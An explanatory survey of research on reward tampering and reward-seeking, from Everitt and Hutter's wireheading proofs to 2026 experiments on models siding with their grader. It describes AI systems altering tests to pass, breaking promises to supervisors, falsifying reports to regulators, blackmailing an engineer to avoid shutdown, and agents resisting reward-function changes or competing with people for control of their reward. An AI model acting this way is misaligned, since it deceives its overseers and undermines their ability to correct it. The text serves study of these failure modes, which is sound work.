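Better training signals don't answer Dewey's objection, because an agent that maximises reward still gains by taking control of the reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that incentive by combining the convenience of reward with Hibbard's idea that an agent should score the state of the world. Their agent doesn't know the right utility function, but a person who knows it scores the state of the world and sends the score as a reward. The agent uses the reward to infer the function.

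This changes nothing by itself. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary RL agent does. If it observes a reward of 1, it concludes that the right utility function assigns 1 to the present state, so it expects the state with the highest observed reward to have the highest utility.

They illustrated this with chess. The agent is two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1 and one-third confident that losing is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. If it loses and leaves the sensor alone, its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3. If it instead loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to read 1, it will take the reading as proof that losing was good, so this plan is worth 1. The agent has tampered with the evidence about its goal in order to get an easier goal.

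Their repair is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent makes two predictions of the reward it will see: one from its knowledge of how the world and its sensors work, and one from its beliefs about the utility function. An action is allowed only if the two predictions match in every state it might lead to. With the rigged sensor, the first prediction gives a reading of 1 for certain, while the second gives it a probability of one third, so the agent may not rig the sensor. For the actions that remain, the value of an action a comes down to

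V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, C(u) is the agent's current confidence in utility function u, and u(s) is the score that u gives s. The sum runs over all states and utility functions. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compared this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't convince anyone that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

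The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left extending it to a lifetime of actions for later work. It also holds only if the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports the score accurately, and they had no robust way to guarantee that. Above all, the person in the model always sends the correct score. A sincere but mistaken person would teach the agent the wrong utility function, and the restriction on the agent's actions would not prevent this.

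### When the signal may be false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues dropped the assumption that the reward is correct unless the agent interferes. In their model every state has a true reward and an observed one, and the two may differ for any reason, including a bug or a badly chosen reward. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Another is a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor.

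"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) proves that no agent can be guaranteed to do well if errors in the reward can take any form. In the worst case, every agent's shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot may suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one, and the robot cannot tell from experience which it is.

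They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of states with false rewards and making true reward plentiful. Even then, an agent that treated reward purely as evidence and tried to maximise the true reward could still do almost as badly as possible. Treating reward as evidence was therefore "no magic bullet". This is because an agent in ordinary RL learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a reward that is falsely high.

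Other sources of information can help an agent identify the true rewards. Suppose there are two states, and the agent knows that at most one gives false readings. An ordinary RL agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but if one reading is false, they could also both be 0 or both be 1. Now suppose that each state also gives a reading of the other's reward, and the readings from both states are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The agent can then be sure that these are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to give false readings. In general, an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state's reward from a state known to give true readings, or from more than twice as many states as could give false ones. Everitt and colleagues thought that stories about human life, or careful human evaluations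 in a laboratory, could realistically meet this condition.

They also tested a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward passes a threshold, rather than seeking the highest reward. On a small grid, some squares were worth 0.9, and one false square displayed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. A standard RL agent spent nearly all its time on the false square, so it observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true average of 0.0092. Quantilising agents observed about the same reward and earned a true average between 0.67 and 0.77, although individual runs varied a lot.

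Both methods depend on false rewards being limited. Cross-checking fails if all the sources share one mistake, because the agent can't distinguish a world where every report is right from one where every report is wrong in the same way. If people generally approve of something harmful, asking more people makes the agent more confident that it is good. Quantilising works when good options greatly outnumber false ones, but an AGI that can invent new ways to fool its sensors could reverse that ratio.

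### Judging plans by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) returned to agents that might alter the reward function itself. Their solution is for the agent to judge every imagined future by its current reward function, an idea they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for self-modifying programs.

Suppose a task lasts ten steps. Honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, while tampering earns 1 per step but leaves the task undone. A standard agent tampers because it would receive a total reward of 10, compared with 8 for honest work. An agent that evaluates futures with its current reward function does the task, because that function gives 8 to honest work and 0 to a future in which the task is undone.

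This requires an agent that can use the reward function to evaluate situations it has only imagined. An agent that instead learns to predict the rewards it receives may look similar, but if it ever tampers by accident, it will learn that tampering increases its rewards.

The design must also specify what the agent assumes about its own future actions. Suppose the designers plan to replace the reward function after step five, and what the agent does after that will earn nothing under the old function. An agent that foresees this expects a reward of 4 (five steps at 0.8 each) if it allows the change and 8 if it prevents it. It will therefore protect its reward function from its designers as well as from accidents and intruders. Everitt and Hutter instead propose an agent that plans as though all its later actions will follow the present function. This agent expects 8 either way, so it has no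 reason to resist the change.

Such an agent tolerates correction but is careless about it. In their example, an agent that makes diamonds can predict that its user will want no more than a million and will then try to change the agent's reward function. It starts an unstoppable diamond-making process anyway, because its current reward function counts diamonds. It would also walk over a switch that reverses its goals if that were the shortest path.

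None of this helps if the reward function was wrong from the start. Suppose it gives 0.8 a step for making people happy and 0.95 for making Yudkowsky's molecular smileys. Over ten steps, the agent compares 8 with 9.5 and makes smileys, even though its reward function is intact. Everitt and Hutter treated this as a separate problem, which they called reward gaming, and considered it promising to have people keep correcting the function with feedback. But then the agent can interfere with the feedback. One of their hypothetical agents invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, which is the same objection Powell raised in 2006.

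Planning by the current estimate also removes the incentive to do this, as long as the estimate is always good enough to reject plans that would take control away from people. Everitt and Hutter also discussed a more radical design, in which the agent treats what the user wants as a fixed, hidden fact and all feedback as evidence about it. The agent then can't plan to shift its own conclusions to suit itself. However, the designers have to specify how feedback depends on what the user wants, including after tampering, because the agent never observes the hidden fact and so can't learn this from data. The designers may therefore make errors in their assumptions about how people express their wishes, instead of in the reward function.

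### Whether a reward-trained agent wants reward

The work on tampering assumes that an agent trained by reward will pursue reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed this in an essay called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which are widely used to train neural networks by reward. In their simplest form, each training step changes the network's parameters θ by

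Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely, α is a small constant, and the reward R sets the size of the change. Reward therefore acts on the network from outside, strengthening whatever computations led to the action. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

Turner imagined a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While it earns those rewards, the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the habits that get rubbish into bins. The robot may later understand what the button does, but knowing that pressing the button would change its habits gives it no reason to press it, unless training has already made it care about the button. In the ten-step example, the robot might know that tampering earns 10 and still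 prefer the plan that gets the work done.

Turner's argument is weaker if the robot happens to press the button during training. One press would earn a large reward, and the same formula would then strengthen button-pressing. An agent that understood this could avoid the button to protect its present values, which is similar to the reason Hibbard gave for not taking methamphetamine. A simple agent exploring at random could not make that choice.

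Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne reached the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Once that works, the agent does best by keeping the 1 there permanently. Since more energy and more defences always make the 1 slightly more secure, the agent ends up competing with people for resources.

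They listed the assumptions behind this, which in paraphrase are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably achieve it.
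6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Turner could grant all six for an agent that plans to maximise reward. The disagreement is about the set-up's assumption that the agent treats reward as information about its goal. Turner's robot could run the experiment with the paper, learn exactly how its reward works and go back to the rubbish, because neither hypothesis is about anything it wants.

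Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent was made. AIXI satisfies it because its program searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. A network trained by policy gradients may or may not satisfy it. Training on one task favours habits suited to that task, but training on thousands of different tasks also favours finding out what earns reward and doing it, since that works in all of them. Whether a trained network satisfies the assumption is a question for experiment, and researchers have since begun to measure reward-seeking in language models.

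If Turner is right, the objection that led Hibbard to withdraw his proposal no longer applies, but the proposal also can't guarantee what the machine will value. Rewarding a machine for human happiness would strengthen whatever it was attending to when people became happy, which might be their happiness or just their smiles.

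## Reward training in large AI models, 2017 to 2026

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Hibbard's plan needed a program that could score a machine's conduct. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out a practical way to train one. They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a neural network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a complicated new behaviour.

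AI companies later applied the method to LLMs, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B. Engineers then fit a reward model r, which gives every response a score, so that the scores predict people's choices. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, for clips of behaviour. For two responses it becomes

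P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A, and for a 3-point lead it predicts 95 percent. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. RL then trains the LLM to write responses that score highly.

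Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores rank responses without showing whether any of them is acceptable. If the raters see two bad answers, the reward model learns only which is less bad. The formula also can't represent the circular preferences that McCulloch reported in rats. If 90 percent of people choose A over B, 90 percent choose B over C and 90 percent choose C over A, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. According to *B-Pref*, the formula also doesn't account for raters' particular biases, which can lead to wrong conclusions about what they prefer. If raters regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to reward confidence.

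### RLHF and Hibbard's design

Hibbard also planned to train a judge first and then use it to reward a more capable machine. But his judge would have detected happiness in people's faces and voices, whereas a reward model predicts how a rater would compare responses and doesn't measure anyone's happiness. The rater usually judges a piece of advice before anyone has followed it, so advice that sounds kind and turns out badly can still score well. Powell's objection has less force here, though, because an LLM that can only write responses during training can't raise its score by rewiring anyone's brain.

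LLMs also have a different starting point from Hibbard's machine, which would have learned its conduct from reward. Before an LLM receives any reward, it has already learned from human text how people write, including how they argue about right and wrong. When it behaves decently, reward is therefore only part of the reason.

Reward training makes some of the model's existing behaviours more common, along with anything that tends to accompany them. Suppose that half of a model's answers are helpful, and that 60 percent of the helpful answers and 40 percent of the unhelpful ones contain flattery. Half of all answers are then flattering. If training raises the share of helpful answers to 70 percent, flattery rises to 54 percent, although nobody rewarded it. The Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, gives the size of the change:

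ΔT = Cov(w, z)

Here T is the average level of the trait, z is its level in a particular answer, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a very simple policy. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and never on the trait, but the trait still spread when it was positively correlated with that quality and declined when the correlation was negative. This supports a worry that follows from Turner's argument: a machine rewarded for human happiness may learn to value people's smiles instead.

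### Siding with the grader

Companies now also train LLMs on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The reward model or checking program that scores the LLM's output is called the grader. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intent, so developers can't detect reward-seeking by watching ordinary behaviour.

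Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

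The researchers used this indirect method because simpler ones had misled them. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users wanted. When they used documents about a single authority, a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

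They applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in one RL run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

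Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The early snapshot broke its promise 40 percent of the time after the first set and 24 percent after the second, a gap of 16 points. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed a similar pattern.

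The 9 percent figure is as worrying as the 87 percent, because an examiner who saw only the second copy would conclude that reward training had produced a fairly honest model, when its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. In one run, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise.

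These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. They considered other explanations for the trend, such as better recall of the documents in later snapshots, and found none that accounted for it.

The early snapshot fits Turner's claim that a network can learn from reward without pursuing it, while the late one shows that a network can come to pursue reward with more training. The experiment doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The snapshots in the promise test did what they expected the grader to reward, but they did not tamper with the grader (wireheading).

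Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Redwood had rewarded them whenever a program accepted their code, without checking how they got it accepted, and both learned to alter the tests. The paper calls this reward hacking, but this report calls it reward tampering because the tests compute the reward. In the simplest coding test, the original version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader.

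According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier experiments had found that training a model on open cheating makes it misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what the reward favours, so that cheating is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize the reward process, citing *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues' 2024 study of reward tampering.

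### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson is to train it on more kinds of cases. *Physics of RL*, an essay, suggests that this can backfire with reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what earns reward. In the essay's simple mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning.

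As a rough illustration, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, spread evenly over a number of tasks. For each task, it has a habit that works only there, which it uses in 10 percent of its attempts at that task. It also reasons about the grader in 0.1 percent of all its attempts, and this works on every task. With 10 tasks, each habit is rewarded 100 times and the reasoning 10 times. With 100 tasks, each habit and the reasoning are both rewarded 10 times. With 1,000 tasks, each habit is rewarded only once, while the reasoning is still rewarded 10 times. If the reasoning were ten times rarer to begin with, the two would be equal at 1,000 tasks instead of 100.

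The count does not include the effect of rewarded strategies being used more often, which speeds up whichever strategy is ahead. But it matches the essay's main result, that enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Højmark and colleagues add that extra training cases correct a model only if it does worse on them. A model that predicts the grader accurately earns full reward on the new cases too, so they don't correct it.

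### Cheating in tests of released models

Models also cheat when nobody is trying to make them. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in every one of its capability tests. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its runs. METR, which evaluates AI models, found its highest cheating rate for any public model in OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol, though only in one test set-up.

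These figures describe finished models, which also differ in the text they learned from and the rest of their training, so they don't isolate reward training as the cause of cheating. Models can also cheat more on hard or badly worded tasks than on easy ones. Redwood's models are better evidence because Redwood compared the same model before and after training that rewarded accepted code. But cheating could earn reward in that training, and a company that catches and penalises cheating may get a different result.

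### Teaching reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it. They mainly blamed a gap in the models' training in good conduct, the vast majority of which was RLHF on ordinary conversations where the model did not act through software tools. This training had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned of this kind of failure in bottom-up methods.

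Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on about 10,000 generated examples in which the assistant resists a temptation much like those in the tests. This cut the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When they selected the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF, the result was worse, and they concluded that this reward model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

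The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples. Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These matched the larger set's result with 3 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 85 million, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader check for misconduct. Training on cases like the test had partly taught the model to pass the test, much as the models that Tennant and colleagues trained had partly learned the name of the cooperative move.

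The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

Most of this training used no reward. All the figures so far come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses and nobody scores its own attempts. Kutasov and colleagues chose this method because it is quicker to experiment with. They report that using the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no separate figures for that comparison.

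Two other experiments did use RL. In the first, researchers trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents persisted after RL, and the version trained without them also improved. In the second, they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises. The tools were not useful for the exercises, but the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster than with the plain exercises, by a small but significant margin.

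So reward did improve conduct in situations unlike the training, and variety helped. This doesn't contradict *Physics of RL*, because a model could also improve on such tests by getting better at guessing what graders will reward. That explanation is less likely for the training on advice, which involved no grader. But that training also gives less support to the original proposal, because it relied on people writing down principles and a model explaining them. Kutasov and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for good RL. They doubt it would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they say developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

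### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, want AI training to rely far more on reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that in RLHF a person rates an action without seeing its consequences, so the model can't discover anything better than what the rater already appreciates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action does in the world. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than someone who has only read the recipe. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for a scientific agent.

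A single measurement would make a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit what the user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent pursues the current mix of measurements while feedback on the user's satisfaction adjusts the network to improve the mix.

Silver and Sutton think learning from experience could make agents safer in some ways. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is distressing people and change its behaviour. If it had the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, people's concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow any self-improvement. They concede that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances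 to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver and Sutton's proposal is closer to Hibbard's than RLHF is, because the reward again depends on how people fare. In a footnote, they acknowledge that human feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, which the measurements help it maximise. On that reading, the agent does best by making people easier to satisfy, the same objection that led Hibbard to withdraw his proposal.

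In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) replied that adjusting the mix doesn't help if every mix is dangerous. He imagined a network choosing among rewards built from 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and likes on Facebook, and called the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent that maximised a user's fitness scores might force the user to exercise for ever. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to hide or suppress them.

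Byrnes accepts that engineers can usually correct a badly chosen reward today by watching what the agent does and editing the reward. He expects this to work until agents plan well enough to foresee the correction. After that, an agent with the wrong goal will treat correction as an obstacle, and may behave well until it can prevent the edit. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

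Byrnes argues from examples and doesn't prove that every possible mix is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice a bad reward and change it in time, and don't explain why a capable agent would let them. Everitt and Hutter's agent has no incentive to resist the change because it plans as though its reward function will never change, but Silver and Sutton's proposal includes no such feature.

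The reply doesn't apply equally to today's LLMs. Byrnes thinks that a kind response from an LLM is some evidence of a kind disposition, because the model gets most of its behaviour from human text. If an agent had instead learned almost everything from reward, he would expect its kindness to be an act. In the discussion under his essay, he was too hopeful in calling o3's dishonesty a minor problem that the big companies would correct very soon without new ideas. AISI later found cheating in GPT-5.4.

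Byrnes nevertheless thinks there is probably a reward function that produces a capable and compassionate agent. In his view, the human brain also learns by reinforcement, and some people are both very capable and kind. He attributes their kindness to innate social drives, which make caring about others and following norms rewarding in themselves. Nobody yet knows how that part of the brain's reward system works.
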